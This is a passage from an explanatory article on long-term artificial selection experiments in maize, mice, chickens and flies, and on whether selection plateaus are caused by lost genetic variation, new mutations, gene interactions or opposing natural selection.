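Leng also tested the breeder's equation by using each line's heritability and variation in one block of ten generations to predict its response in the next. Only 5 of the 24 predictions were reasonably accurate, while 14 were too high and 5 too low.

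He predicted oil content more accurately when he broke it into parts. Most of the oil in a kernel is in the germ, the part that grows into a new plant. Between generations 6 and 40 of the high oil line, the germ grew from 14% to 21.5% of the kernel, and the germ's own oil content rose from 42% to 47%. If both trends continued to generation 60, the germ would make up 26% of the kernel and be half oil, so it would contribute 13 percentage points to the kernel's oil content. Adding 1.9 points for the rest of the kernel gives 14.9%. The actual figure was 14.8%, and the breeder's equation had given 17.2%.

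However, Leng made this calculation after he knew the result. When he used the same method to predict future gains, he expected about one point every ten generations, and the line went on to gain nearly twice that. He also thought the limit would probably lie above 25% oil, a level the line never reached.

Researchers on both sides of the dispute made errors, some predicting plateaus that did not occur and others predicting steady progress in lines that then slowed down.

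### The high lines today

The University of Illinois last grew the high oil line as a breeding population in 2010, at cycle 108. The line averaged 20.6% oil that year, compared with 21.8% in 2000. Because the two figures come from different seasons, they don't show whether the line had stopped responding to selection. The university ended selection because interest in high-oil maize had faded.

The high oil line had no replicate, but breeders in China have produced a similar result. According to *Genetic dissection of QTLs for oil content in four maize DH populations*, they raised the oil content of the Beijing High Oil population from 4.71% to 15.55% in 18 cycles of selection. The Illinois line took about 50 generations to reach that level.

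The high-protein line is the only one of the four original lines still under selection. It had completed 116 cycles by 2017, but Heller found no upward trend in its protein content since 1978. The 2021 review *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* still describes progress in both high lines as continuing for more than 100 cycles, but the annual records no longer support that description for protein.

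It is less clear whether genetic progress has stopped completely, because the researchers have changed instruments several times since 1978 and growing conditions vary. As a check, they grow an inbred line derived from cycle 90 that should stay genetically almost constant. Its protein content has also drifted down over the past 13 years, so worse conditions or different instruments could be hiding a small gain.

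Growing old and new seed in the same field avoids part of this problem. In trials that Dudley describes, protein rose from 22.8% in generation 67 to 26.9% in generation 99. Some of that increase dates from before 1978. In Heller's 2015 comparison, plants from 1964 seed averaged 22.2% protein, those from 2001 seed 29.2%, and the current generation 26.8%. Floods had done more damage to the part of the field where the current plants grew, so the apparent decline after 2001 is not good evidence of a genetic decline.

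The high protein line still contains heritable variation. Its ears vary as much as they ever have, and its seeds germinate well. The researchers founded two new reversed lines from cycle 100, and both have lost protein. Protein in one fell by about 0.68 points a cycle, while protein in the original line, still under selection for more, fell by 0.29 over the same years. The second reversed line fell about twice as fast as the first, but genetic markers suggest that it may have crossed with an older reversed line. Selection can therefore still lower protein after a hundred generations, even though forty years of selecting for more protein have produced no visible increase.

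### Mice after 180 generations

Researchers at Dummerstorf in Germany crossed eight strains of laboratory mice in 1969 and 1970 and have since bred several lines from the mixture, alongside an unselected control line. The carcass-protein mice came from this programme. In 1975 they also began selecting for body weight at six weeks, usually with 60 to 80 breeding pairs. Hill reports that this line was still responding after 100 generations with an N of about 60. The response had begun to level off but had not reached a plateau.

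Robertson's theory predicts a similar result. With an N of 60, a line needs about 84 generations to make half its total gain, and at generation 100 it should still be gaining at more than 40% of its original rate. The result shows that a small population can respond to selection for a very long time, but both sides of the dispute could have predicted it.

The growth line has now passed generation 180. Müller-Eigner, Sanz-Moreno and colleagues (2022), in *Dietary intervention improves health metrics and life expectancy*, found that its males weighed 90 g at six weeks, compared with 35 g for controls, but lived only about half as long. This comparison measures how much heavier the line has become since 1975, but not whether the mice are still getting heavier.

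In *Genomic characterization of the world's longest selection experiment in mouse*, Palma-Vera, Reyer and colleagues (2022) sequenced 25 mice from each Dummerstorf line. In the selected lines, between 57.5% and 81.5% of the DNA sites they examined no longer varied, while more than three quarters still varied in the controls. Part of the loss occurred when the institute moved to a new building and re-established the lines by embryo transfer, using only seven breeding pairs to refound the growth line. The selected traits did not decline, and Palma-Vera and colleagues infer that many of the helpful gene versions had already reached fixation. If so, these lines have used up much of their original variation, as Robertson's theory predicts.

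The same programme has selected two lines for large first litters since 1971. For most of that time, the researchers ranked families by 1.6 times the number of pups plus the litter's weight in grams, as *Dampened HPG axis activity and altered ovarian gene transcription* explains for one of the lines. Including the weight kept them from favouring mothers with many undersized pups. Jahnel, Langhammer and Reinsch (2026) report in *A random regression model for total litter weight in mice* that the two lines averaged 21.7 and 21.0 pups per litter between 2011 and 2022, compared with 11.6 in the control line.

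Although litter size nearly doubled, the gains were only 3.4 and 3.1 of the control line's standard deviations after more than 160 generations, or about 0.02 per generation. Selection was mild, since the researchers often took parents from about half of the families. Inherited differences in litter size also tend to be small. A line can keep responding for a very long time and still gain less in total than Goodale's mice had by generation 35.

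Marit Holt and colleagues ran a separate experiment on litter size in mice for 122 generations. Hill reports that litters in the selected line grew from about 10 pups to about 20, while an unselected control line averaged about 10 at the end. The selected line was still responding somewhat to selection in the last 20 generations. But the researchers had brought in mice from other selected lines during the experiment, so it cannot show what a closed population would have achieved.

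### Separating better genes from better feed

Breeding companies work on a much larger scale than any of these experiments, but their records are harder to interpret because farmers improved feed, housing and disease control while breeders were improving the animals. At Dutch test stations, for example, the back fat of Landrace pigs fell from 45 mm in 1930 to 24 mm in 1990. But giving pigs less feed also makes them leaner, and there was no unselected herd for comparison.

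An unselected control flock solves most of this problem. The breeder sets aside part of the original population and lets it reproduce without selecting for the trait. Decades later, researchers raise its chicks and modern ones in the same building on the same feed. The difference between the two groups is then almost entirely genetic.

Control flocks have to be large, because the average of a small flock drifts by chance, and large flocks are expensive to keep. Natural selection may also change control flocks. If the founders came from highly selected stock, for instance, their descendants may lose some of the earlier gains, which would exaggerate the progress of the modern birds.

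G. B. Havenstein and colleagues made the best-known comparison for broilers, which are chickens raised for meat. Their control flock dated from 1957 and came from crosses of four broiler strains. They raised these birds and a commercial strain from 2001 on two diets, one typical of 1957 and the other of 2001. The table gives the average weights of males at eight weeks, as Hill reports them.

| Strain | 1957 diet | 2001 diet |
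|---|---|---|
| 1957 control | 921 g | 1,009 g |
| 2001 commercial | 3,173 g | 4,402 g |

On the 2001 diet, the modern birds weighed more than four times as much as the controls. The farmer's fifty rounds of selection on paper ended at 6.4 kg, which was optimistic but less absurd than it may have looked.

Better feed added only 88 g to the old strain but 1,229 g to the new one, because the modern birds could use it far better. The genetic share of the improvement therefore depends on the order in which the changes are counted. It is 65% if the strain is changed first and 97% if the diet is changed first. Hill's figure of about 80% is close to the middle.

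An earlier trial had compared the same control flock with a commercial strain from 1991. The commercial birds' lead was 2.32 kg in that trial and 3.14 kg in the one with the 2001 strain. The lead therefore grew by an average of 68 g a year up to 1991 and 82 g a year after that. Any decline in the control flock soon after selection stopped would have come before both trials, so it can't explain the increase between them.

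The poultry company Aviagen made a similar comparison between its 2005 stock and unselected samples of three of its lines that it had kept since 1972. At six weeks the 2005 birds averaged 2,595 g and the controls 1,216 g. Turkeys have changed at a similar pace. A strain from 2003 reached 11 kg in 98 days, while a 1966 control strain took 196 days.

These figures show that broiler breeding had not reached a limit by the early 2000s. They are consistent with Robertson's theory, because a population with an N of 100 would lose only about a fifth of its variation to chance in 44 generations. Breeding companies also select on several traits and use records from relatives, so their results are not a pure test of truncation selection on one measurement.

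Poultry breeders had worried about limits in laying hens since 1955, when G. E. Dickerson pointed out that gains in the breeders' own flocks were not appearing on commercial farms. Later comparisons with control lines did not support this worry. In one comparison, researchers kept hens from control lines founded in 1950, 1958 and 1972 together with commercial hens from 1993. The three control lines produced 34.2, 37.0 and 41.2 g of egg per hen per day, and the commercial hens produced 49.3 g. Output rose by 0.35 g a year in the first interval, 0.30 g in the second and 0.39 g in the third, with no sign of a slowdown. The 1993 hens also turned feed into eggs about a third more efficiently than the 1950 line.

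Part of the explanation may be that the gains came from a different part of the laying period. At the peak most hens already lay on most days, so there is little left to improve. In German tests between 1975 and 1999, total egg production rose mainly because hens kept up a high rate of laying for longer.

Plant breeders have a simpler method because they can store seed. D. N. Duvick and colleagues planted maize hybrids from many years side by side in the American Midwest and repeated the trial in three seasons. Yield rose almost linearly with a hybrid's year of release, by more than 1% of the average yield per year. The newer hybrids had a similar advantage in each season, even though the seasons differed greatly.

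Even a fair comparison can't fully separate genes from farming methods. Hill gives the example of modern cereals, whose shorter straw lets farmers apply more fertiliser without the plants falling over. Much of their higher yield over older cereals depends on that fertiliser. Breeding and farming methods improved together, and neither would have raised yields as much alone.

### Why Hill expected no end to it

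Hill also looked for direct signs that commercial animals were running out of genetic variation, and found few. In two modern broiler lines the heritability of growth was 25% and 32%, no lower than the traditional estimate of 25%, though he admitted that better statistical methods and records can raise such estimates. DNA comparisons suggested that broilers had kept about 80% of the variation found in their wild relative, the red jungle fowl, and laying hens about 70%. In dairy cattle, however, Brito, Bedere and Douhard (2021) describe an "alarming loss of genetic diversity".

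Hill's case for mutation starts from the small experimental lines. After a hundred generations, chance should have removed much of the variation that their founders carried. Since the lines still responded to selection, he reasoned, they must increasingly have relied on mutations that arose after it began. Experiments with inbred mice, which start with almost no genetic variation, show that new mutations can produce such a response. In one, lines selected for high and low weight differed by about 20% of the average weight after 50 generations. Hill estimated from such results that mutation adds about 0.1 percentage points to heritability each generation. He thought this would be enough to sustain much of the response in the long experiments, though he acknowledged that he had no direct evidence that it did.

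One mutation probably did arise during the Illinois experiment. The low protein plants stay green late in the season because they lack a working copy of the gene NAC7. In University of Illinois College of ACES's *Yield-boosting stay-green gene identified from 118-year-old experiment in corn*, the geneticist Stephen Moose says his team has not found the mutation in any other maize. He can't say when it occurred, because faculty members threw out the original 1896 seed in the 1920s. Without that seed, no one can measure how much of the later response came from variation already in Burr's White. Dudley thinks much of it did, because many favourable gene versions were present but rare, and that interactions between genes also contributed.

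The experiments in Hill's review also make selection look somewhat more successful than it is. Few researchers will pay to keep selecting a line for decades after it has stopped responding, so experiments that last a hundred generations are more likely to be ones in which the line kept responding. Goodale's mice, which made no lasting gains in their final 49 generations, are a rare exception. Breeding companies have even less reason to keep unsuccessful lines, or to maintain control flocks for comparison. The published cases show that gains can continue for a hundred generations, but not how often they would in a newly founded line.

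Hill discussed one apparent exception. Racehorses and greyhounds have hardly become faster in decades despite intense selection, and he wrote that he did not know why.

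## Whether heritable variation gets used up

Robertson and Hill agreed that a closed population loses heritable variation every generation, but they disagreed about whether enough new variation replaces it. Robertson's 1960 theory left out mutation, while Hill argued that the response in a long experiment comes increasingly from mutations that arose after selection began.

### The balance between loss and mutation

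The mutational variance, V_M, is the new heritable variation that mutation adds to a trait each generation. It stays about the same whether the population already varies a lot or a little. The loss does depend on the existing variation, because chance removes a fraction 1/(2N) of the additive genetic variance, V_A, each generation. If V_A is high, the loss exceeds V_M and the variation shrinks. If V_A is low, the variation grows. It settles where V_A/2N equals V_M, so

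V_A = 2N × V_M.

A population twice as large therefore keeps twice as much variation indefinitely. For this reason Hill, in *Estimation, effectiveness and opportunities of long term genetic improvement*, advised breeders to keep the effective population size high.

In plants and invertebrates, mutation commonly adds about 0.1 percentage points to heritability each generation, according to *An estimate of fitness reduction from mutation accumulation in a mammal* (Chebib, Jonas and colleagues, 2024). The total variance in the farmer's flock is (200 g)², or 40,000 g², so V_M would be 40 g² at that rate. The flock's additive variance starts at 10,000 g². With an N of 100, it would settle at 8,000 g², and the flock would keep gaining about 70 g a generation, compared with 88 g in the first. With an N of 20, it would settle at 1,600 g², enough for a gain of only 14 g a generation.

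Reaching that balance takes a long time. Hill (1982), in *Predictions of response to artificial selection from new mutations*, worked out how the response builds up. If each mutation has a small effect, the gain from new mutations after t generations of selection is

2N × i × (V_M/σ) × (1 − e^(−t/2N)) per generation.

The table adds this to the gain from the founders' variation, which shrinks as Robertson's theory predicts.

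| Generations of selection so far | N = 20, founders' variation only | N = 20, with mutation | N = 100, founders' variation only | N = 100, with mutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 g | 88 g | 88 g | 88 g |
| 50 | 25 g | 35 g | 69 g | 84 g |
| 100 | 7 g | 20 g | 53 g | 81 g |
| 200 | 1 g | 15 g | 32 g | 77 g |
| Eventually | 0 g | 14 g | 0 g | 70 g |

With an N of 100, mutation increases the flock's total gain by only about 4% over the first 20 generations, 10% over 50 and 22% over 100. Hill similarly concluded from his simulations that new mutations are unlikely to matter much for about the first 20 generations, but can afterwards contribute enough to prevent a plateau. Their contribution starts sooner if some have large effects.

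Mutations contribute slowly because each one starts as a single copy. If a mutation worth 20 g arises in one of the farmer's 1,000 birds, it has a less than 2% chance of spreading to the whole flock, and it would take many generations to become common. A flock ten times larger, bred in the same way, would produce ten times as many mutations, each with the same chance of spreading.

These figures hold only if mutations are as likely to raise weight as to lower it, act additively, and don't harm survival or fertility. Hill also warned that the eventual gain can't keep rising in proportion to N in very large populations, because the same mutations would recur and the balance would take too long to reach.

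### Starting from inbred stock

The most direct test is to select in a population that starts with almost no heritable variation, such as an inbred strain. Its members are nearly identical genetically after many generations of mating between close relatives, so any lasting response to selection must come almost entirely from new mutations.

Hill reviewed several early experiments on bristle number in fruit flies. K. Mather and L. G. Wigan selected for 53 generations in a line with an N of only about 12, and bristle number changed in jumps. Hill's simulations produced the same pattern when mutations of large effect occasionally arose in a small population. B. Hollingdale and J. S. F. Barker used a much larger population but stopped after 20 generations, when the response was 0.27 bristles. Hill's formula predicts a gain of 0.0014 bristles in the first generation, far too little to measure.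 Most experiments on new mutations had stopped by generation 20, which helps explain why breeders usually ignored such mutations.

The estimates of V_M from these and other fly experiments were mostly close to 0.1% of the environmental variance. Using that figure, Hill predicted that mutation alone would eventually add 0.4 bristles a generation in B. H. Yoo's fly lines, which came from a genetically varied stock and had an N of about 70. The lines gained about 0.3 bristles a generation between generations 50 and 80. The agreement is encouraging but not conclusive, because at that N chance would have left about 60% of the founders' variation at generation 65, and that variation may have produced part of the gain.

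The inbred mice that Hill cited avoid this problem. In *Genetic basis of response to 50 generations of selection on body weight*, Keightley (1998) put the 20% difference between the high and low lines after 50 generations at about three standard deviations. Goodale's mice, which began with ordinary variation, gained about seven standard deviations in a single direction in 35 generations. Mutation alone can therefore produce a clear response, but the response was slow in Keightley's small lines.

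Inbred strains may still contain some old variation. In a selection experiment on flowering time in inbred maize, *Standing variation and new mutations both contribute to a fast response* attributes the rapid change to both old variation and new mutations. Chebib and colleagues checked for old variation by sequencing the founding brother and sister before starting their mouse experiment. They found 130 sites that varied, about the number they expected from recent mutation alone in a strain mated brother to sister for hundreds of generations.

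They bred 55 separate lines of mice from this pair for 21 generations. Because they chose parents at random, the inherited differences that built up between lines measured the supply of new mutations. For weight at six weeks, new mutations added an estimated 0.93 percentage points of heritability per generation by one method of analysis (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 1.5). A second method, which used only the differences between line averages, gave an estimate of 0.31 (0.11 to 0.81).

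Both estimates are well above the 0.1 that Hill used, although the intervals are wide. The strain has unusually active mobile DNA, which copies itself into new places and may create extra variation. If 0.31 were typical, mutation alone could maintain a heritability of nearly 40% in a population with an N of 100, compared with about 25% to 32% for weight in broilers. Chebib and colleagues note that such calculations imply natural selection limits the variation in a population, presumably because many mutations have harmful side effects.

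### When most mutations lower the trait

A large supply of mutations is of little use to a breeder if nearly all of them move the trait the wrong way. Hill's theory covers this case too. If f is the fraction of the mutational variance that comes from mutations raising the trait, the eventual response in a fairly large population is

R = 4N × i × (V_M/σ) × f.

When mutations in both directions are equally common and equally strong, f is one half and the farmer's eventual gain is 70 g a generation, as in the table. If f is only 0.1, the gain drops to 14 g, even though mutation adds the same amount of variation.

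*Experimental Evolution with Caenorhabditis Nematodes* (Teotónio, Estes and colleagues, 2017) describes inbred lines of the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* that researchers selected for larger or smaller bodies for 48 generations. Selection quickly made the worms smaller but did not make them larger. According to the review, this is because most mutations affecting body size reduce it. A breeder who had selected only for larger worms could easily have concluded that the lines had no new variation.

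Chebib and colleagues found a weaker bias of the same kind in their mice. They compared the lines with controls grown from embryos frozen near the start of the experiment, so the controls had few new mutations. The lines were lighter than the controls and had tails about 1% shorter. Since the researchers had chosen parents at random, this difference suggests that mutations reduce size on average.

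Hill based his assumption of equal effects on fly bristles, where accumulated mutations hardly change the average. He acknowledged in 1982 that the assumption was less likely to hold for traits closely tied to survival and reproduction, or in populations that breeders had already selected heavily. When he later speculated about racehorses, he favoured the explanation that mutations still occur but all make horses slower. He called this explanation weak too, partly because other animals can run faster.

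### Comparing small and large populations

Robertson's theory and Hill's both predict larger gains in larger populations, but for different reasons. In Robertson's theory, a large population loses less of what its founders carried. The gain over 50 generations, divided by the gain in the first, should be

2N × (1 − e^(−50/2N)).

This comes to about 18 when N is 10 and 44 when N is 100, and it can't exceed 50.

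In 1990, K. E. Weber and L. T. Diggins plotted this ratio against N for the experiments whose fifty-generation gains fell just below Robertson's prediction. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory attributes the shortfall to variation removed by selection, since Robertson's simple formula includes only losses due to chance.

A second curve on the plot includes mutation, with V_M set at a thousandth of the initial genetic variance. By Hill's formula, mutation at this rate raises the expected ratio by only about 3%. With the farmer's figures, the increase would be about 10% at an N of 100. The plot is good evidence for Robertson's account of the first fifty generations, but that is too short a time to settle the dispute about mutation.

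Other comparisons seem more favourable to mutation. If the response came only from the founders' variation, each increase in N × i should bring a smaller improvement than the last, because a large population already saves nearly all the useful versions. The response to new mutations should instead rise in a straight line. In 1980 Eisen reviewed experiments on growth in mice and found such a rise in the total response. L. P. Jones, R. Frankham and Barker drew a curve through their results for 50 generations of selection on fly bristles, but Hill thought a straight line would have fitted almost as well.

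These results are suggestive at best. Robertson's curve is itself nearly straight when populations are small, and most experimental populations are small.

Robertson's theory predicts a much lower limit for populations that have passed through a bottleneck, a temporary reduction to a few parents, so these populations provide a sharper test. Frankham reviewed such experiments in 1980. According to Hill, bottlenecks reduced the short-term response as predicted, but the long-term response did not match Robertson's theory. Frankham proposed that most of the later response came from mutations that arose after the bottleneck, and Hill's theory supports this explanation. Hill suggested that breeders could start a long programme from a narrow base, provided that they kept the population large afterwards.

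### What the genomes show

Geneticists can learn little about the underlying genes from the shape of a response curve. In 50-generation experiments with flies, described by Hill (2012) in *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era*, a model with infinitely many genes of tiny effect fitted the results almost as well as models in which genes had a range of effects. To find out which genes changed, researchers need to examine the DNA.

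One approach is to cross a high line with a low line and look for stretches of DNA that their descendants inherit along with the trait. Laurie, Chasalow and colleagues (2004) used this approach on the Illinois maize lines in *The Genetic Architecture of Response to Long-Term Artificial Selection for Oil Concentration*. The high and low oil lines had been crossed at generation 70, and further generations of mating had separated neighbouring genes. Hill reports that at least 50 regions of the genome contributed to the difference in oil content, and that none accounted for more than 2% of it.

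However, the two oil lines were 34 of the original standard deviations apart at generation 61, so a region that accounted for the maximum 2% of the difference would be worth about two thirds of a standard deviation, similar to the genes in Roberts's mice. But selection had more genes to act on in the maize than in the mice, and the true number may be well above 50. As Dudley points out, the number of regions a study detects depends on how many markers and plant lines it uses.

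The maize cross can't show whether a useful version was already present in Burr's White in 1896 or arose later. A long-running chicken experiment in Virginia provides better evidence. In 1957 researchers crossed seven partly inbred lines of White Plymouth Rock chickens. They have since bred one line from the heaviest birds at eight weeks and another from the lightest, with some restrictions to limit inbreeding. Hill reports an eightfold difference in weight after 37 generations. *Standing genetic variation as a major contributor to adaptation* (Sheng, Pettersson and colleagues, 2015) reports a sixteenfold difference by generation 57.

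In about 100 regions of the genome, the heavy line had fixed one version and the light line another. Both versions were probably present in the founders, because a mutation that arose later in one line would rarely produce this pattern. But chance can also fix different versions in different lines, so the pattern alone doesn't show that a region affects weight.

To find out which regions affected weight, Sheng and colleagues crossed birds from generation 40 of the two lines and bred from the mixture for 15 generations. They compared the weights of birds that had inherited different versions of each region. Of the 99 regions they could test separately, 16 appeared to affect weight, at a threshold where about a fifth of such findings would be false. Each copy of the heavy line's version added about 17 g on average. Two copies at all 16 regions would add about 540 g, or 44% of the 1,242 g difference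 between the lines at generation 40. The eight regions that passed a stricter threshold account for about 20% of the difference.

In two of the 16 regions, the heavy line had fixed the version that makes birds lighter. Robertson had warned that chance would sometimes do this in a small population, but selection for a useful gene nearby could also have fixed the worse version.

Sheng and colleagues estimate that fixation in these regions used up about half of the additive genetic variance during the first 40 generations. This fits Robertson's expectation that selection would use up much of the variation, but the heavy line kept responding. Founder versions with effects too small to detect could explain much of the remaining difference between the lines, and new mutations could explain some of it.

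There is also evidence for one such mutation. Pettersson, Johansson and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamics of Adaptive Alleles in Divergently Selected Body Weight Lines of Chickens*, compared birds from generations 40, 50 and 53. Most gene frequencies changed only slightly, but in the heavy line a long stretch of chromosome 1 suddenly lost almost all its variation.

The researchers could date the change because they had split off a branch at generation 45 and stopped selecting it. Its birds had lost some, but not all, of their variation in the same stretch. A useful version must therefore have started spreading between generations 40 and 45, and it had taken over in the selected line by generation 50. The stretch was too long to be old, since repeated mating would have broken it up. Pettersson and colleagues concluded that a new mutation with a strong effect on weight was the most likely explanation,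 but they did not identify the mutation.

The sequence of events fits both theories. Founder variation produced much of the early response, and a mutation seems to have contributed only after 40 generations. But we can't tell from one probable mutation how much of the later gain came from mutation in general.

### Variation hidden in gene interactions

Örjan Carlborg and colleagues proposed in 2006 that selection can also release variation that was already in the population. The idea relies on epistasis, in which the effect of one gene depends on which versions of other genes an animal carries.

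Suppose version A of one gene adds 20 g to a chicken's weight, but only if the bird also has version B of another gene. If 10% of the birds have B, A adds only 2 g on average. A gene's contribution to the variance depends on the square of its average effect, so A contributes only 1% of what it would if every bird had B. As selection makes B more common, the variation due to A can grow up to a hundredfold without any mutation. A breeder would see continued gains in a population that had seemed to be running out of variation.

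Carlborg's evidence came from crosses between the Virginia lines, in which some genes had large effects that depended on others.

Hill replied that hidden variation can't explain the experiments that started from inbred stock. If all the animals carry the same versions of their genes, selection has no hidden combinations to release. This is a strong argument that mutation can produce a continuing response without old interactions. Interactions could still have contributed in the Virginia chickens or the Illinois maize, whose founders varied genetically.

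Hill later gave a statistical reason why breeders usually see little sign of epistasis. If one version of each gene is rare, very few animals carry the rare versions of any given pair of genes. Almost all the differences between animals then look additive, however strongly the genes interact. He also cited a study of nearly a million maize plants that found no substantial interactions affecting flowering time, although results differed in rice and thale cress, which usually fertilise themselves.

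But this doesn't fully address Carlborg's hypothesis that gene interactions which once contributed little variation may contribute more after selection has made rare gene versions common.

Pettersson and colleagues considered whether the sudden change on chromosome 1 could have come from an old variant that became useful because selection had changed another gene. For the variant to spread so abruptly, the other gene would also have had to change quickly. They found no sign of such a change elsewhere in the genome, so a new mutation was the simpler explanation.

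Recent work with flies suggests that interactions also influence which new mutations are useful. *Why are we all not ten feet tall (or point masses)?* (Baer and Teotónio, 2026) discusses an experiment by L. J. King and K. McGuigan on wing size, a measure of body size. King and McGuigan started with five inbred strains from one wild population and bred about 64 lines from each for 32 generations, with almost no selection. They left out one strain because it reproduced poorly.

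Mutations tended to reduce wing size in the smallest strain and the two largest, with a greater reduction in the large strains. They had no detectable effect in the strain of intermediate size. Unless the strains mutate at different rates, the effect of a mutation must depend on the genes already present. Yet geneticists find mostly additive variation in natural populations. Baer and Teotónio suggest this may be because mutations with strong interactions are so harmful that natural selection removes most of them.

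For a breeder, this result may mean that useful mutations become scarcer as the trait increases. If so, mutation could keep adding variation while the gains from selection shrank. But the experiment had only four usable strains of one fly species, and the original five differed in wing size by only about 10%. By contrast, the Virginia heavy line was about three quarters heavier than its founders by generation 40, shortly before the probable mutation for still greater weight began to spread.

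## Why some lines stop while heritable variation remains

A line stops responding to selection when it runs out of heritable variation, but it can also stop while plenty remains. The breeder's equation, R = h²S, assumes that the selected parents all breed equally well, that nothing caps the trait, and that better genes show up in the measurement. If one of these assumptions is wrong, the response can fall to zero while the animals still differ genetically. Eisen's mice, for example, had stopped gaining in litter weight, but they responded at once when he selected for lighter litters.

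### Four tests of a stopped line

Geneticists have four main ways to find out why a line has stopped responding. They can relax selection by choosing parents at random, reverse it by breeding from the lowest-ranked animals, cross the line with another, or change the animals' environment.

| Test | If the trait changes | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Relax selection | A fall suggests that natural selection was opposing the breeder and that heritable variation remains | Natural selection was not the obstacle, or it has no variation left to act on |
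| Reverse selection | Heritable variation remains, though it may be useless in the original direction | The line probably has little usable variation |
| Cross with another stopped line, then select | The two lines had kept different useful versions of genes | The lines share the same useful versions, or something else limits the trait |
| Change the environment, then select | The old conditions were hiding genetic differences | The cause lies elsewhere |

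Each of these tests can mislead. A relaxed line may decline because of disease, so researchers need a control line for comparison. Crossed animals often outperform both parent lines at first because of hybrid vigour. Each parent line has accumulated harmful recessive versions of genes that the other lacks, so the offspring rarely have two copies of any of them. This advantage usually shrinks in later generations, so researchers must continue selecting for some time to tell whether the limit has moved. Better feed raises growth at once, so researchers must check whether the line then improves from one generation to the next.

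### When natural selection opposes the breeder

Suppose one copy of a gene version makes a chicken 300 g heavier, but chicks with two copies die before hatching. The farmer's cut-off may eventually leave only carriers as parents. A quarter of their chicks inherit two copies and die, and two thirds of the survivors have one copy. The version therefore adds 200 g to the flock's average weight. Further selection can't increase this, because a third of the surviving chicks in every generation lack the version. The flock has reached a plateau even though carriers are still 300 g heavier than the other birds.

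If the farmer then chooses parents at random, the share of carriers falls from two thirds to a half, then to 40%, then to a third, and the version's contribution falls from 200 g to 150 g, then to 120 g, then to 100 g. If she instead breeds only from birds without the version, she loses the whole 200 g in one generation. Either relaxing or reversing selection would reveal variation that she could not use to make the flock heavier.

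B. H. Yoo's fruit flies are a well-studied example of this kind of conflict. *Long-term selection for a quantitative character in large replicate populations of Drosophila* (1980) describes six lines that Yoo selected for more abdominal bristles for 86 to 89 generations, using the top 20% as parents. The lines continued to respond for at least 75 generations. On average they gained more than 36 additive genetic standard deviations, or 51 times the first generation's response. For an effective population size (N) of about 70, Robertson's theory predicts about 64 times the first response over the full experiment, so the total gain was not surprisingly large.

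The pattern of the response was harder to predict. Most lines had at least one burst of faster gain in later generations, and some reached a plateau. When Yoo stopped selecting, most lines quickly lost much of their gain.

In the fourth paper of the series, Yoo, Nicholas and Rathie (1980) relaxed selection in branches split off at different generations to find out when the lines had become so unstable. Branches from the first 19 generations lost little of their gain, but later ones lost much more. The researchers linked these losses to lethal genes that raise bristle number, much like the gene in the farmer's flock. The same genes had helped to cause the bursts of faster gain.

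The flies also still had heritable variation. In the third paper, Yoo (1980) compared half-siblings after more than 85 generations of selection and estimated that heritability in five of the six lines was as high as in the original population. For the fifth paper, Yoo (1980) kept pedigrees of four lines for nine generations and found that natural selection was lowering their bristle number.

In *Selection for a threshold character in Drosophila II. Homeostatic behaviour*, Latter found that selected fly lines quickly lost an appreciable part of their gain when they mated at random in crowded cultures. In *Variation of Scutellar Bristles in Drosophila IV. Effects of Selection*, Fraser, Scowcroft and colleagues (1965) identified three levels of bristle number at which selection became relatively ineffective. They attributed these levels to natural selection holding the lines in a new balance,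 not necessarily to a loss of variation.

Genes may also interact in ways that hide variation. *Selection for a threshold character in Drosophila III. Genetic control of variability* describes two large lines that averaged 8.7 and 8.1 bristles after about 50 generations of selection. It proposes that lines at this level still have genetic variation, which affects bristle number only in flies with particular combinations of other genes. Crossing the line with another might reveal this variation, but relaxing selection might not.

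Fertility problems often accompany a plateau. In one line described in *Regular responses to selection I. Description of responses*, bristle number rose from 19.6 to 24.2 by generation 20, with the gains getting smaller. It then jumped to 28 by generation 24 and levelled off just below 30. At that level many matings failed, and soon after generation 40 only one of the original female sublines remained. The slowdown at generation 20 was clearly not a limit. The later plateau may have been one, but the failed matings suggest that poor reproduction was at least partly responsible.

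Similar conflicts occur in poultry. Clayton describes an experiment in which I. M. Lerner selected chickens for longer shanks, making good progress in the first half of the experiment before reaching a plateau. Lerner showed that natural selection was partly responsible. He looked for the same effect on egg production but did not find it.

The light line of the Virginia chickens shrank steadily for about 25 generations and then stopped. Groen Kennisnet suggests that the smallest birds may have been unable to reproduce, or that birds with genes for even smaller size may not have looked any smaller. Reversing selection to favour heavier birds would show whether the line still had heritable variation. Hill notes that some birds in the light line are anorexic, which would support the first explanation if they also breed poorly.

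### Mice that will not run any further

Natural selection in the opposite direction is a less likely explanation for the plateau in a long experiment on voluntary exercise in mice. The experiment began in 1993 with 224 mice from a genetically varied stock. After two generations of random mating, the researchers divided the descendants into eight closed lines of ten breeding pairs each. They have selectively bred four of the lines for running and kept the other four as controls.

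Each young mouse has access to a wheel for six days, and the researchers count its revolutions on days 5 and 6. In the selected lines, they breed from the male and the female that ran furthest in each family. This differs from truncation selection across a whole line, because the best mouse in a poor family becomes a parent while the second-best in an excellent family does not. But every family contributes to the next generation, which slows the loss of variation. N is about 35 in each line.

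Hillis, Yadgary and colleagues (2024) report in *Large changes in detected selection signatures after a selection limit in mice* that three of the four lines reached a plateau at about generation 22 and the fourth a few generations later. The mice were then running 2.5 to 3 times as far as the controls. With an N of 35, chance would have removed only about 27% of the original variation by that point. The experiment has since reached generation 100, with interruptions.

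The lines still had heritable variation in running distance when they stopped responding to selection. *Can a Hybrid Line Break a Selection Limit on Behavioral Evolution* (Hiramatsu, Careau and Garland, 2024) also cites earlier analyses that found no sign that natural selection caused the plateau.

Hillis and colleagues compared DNA from runners and controls at generations 22 and 61. At generation 22, they found 258 regions in which the selected and control lines differed consistently. Using the same analysis at generation 61, they found only 11, and the strongest regions from the two generations hardly overlapped. Better data can't explain the higher count at generation 22, because the samples from that generation were less precise. If selection had simply finished fixing the useful genes, the same regions should have continued to distinguish runners from controls for many generations afterwards.

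Few of the important genes seem to have reached fixation by the plateau. In the 13 regions that differed most clearly at generation 22, the selected lines had fixed about 9% of the variable sites, much the same as the controls. The genetic make-up of the selected lines kept changing for another 39 generations, although the distance the mice ran did not increase. Hillis and colleagues call this "genetic churn".

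A physical constraint could explain why some lines stop improving while heritable variation remains. Suppose that joint pain stops a mouse from running beyond a certain distance, and that ten genes each have a version that increases running. If the useful versions of any five are enough to bring a mouse to that distance, different lines can reach the same limit with different genes. A line can also lose some useful versions by chance without running less, as long as it keeps enough of the others.

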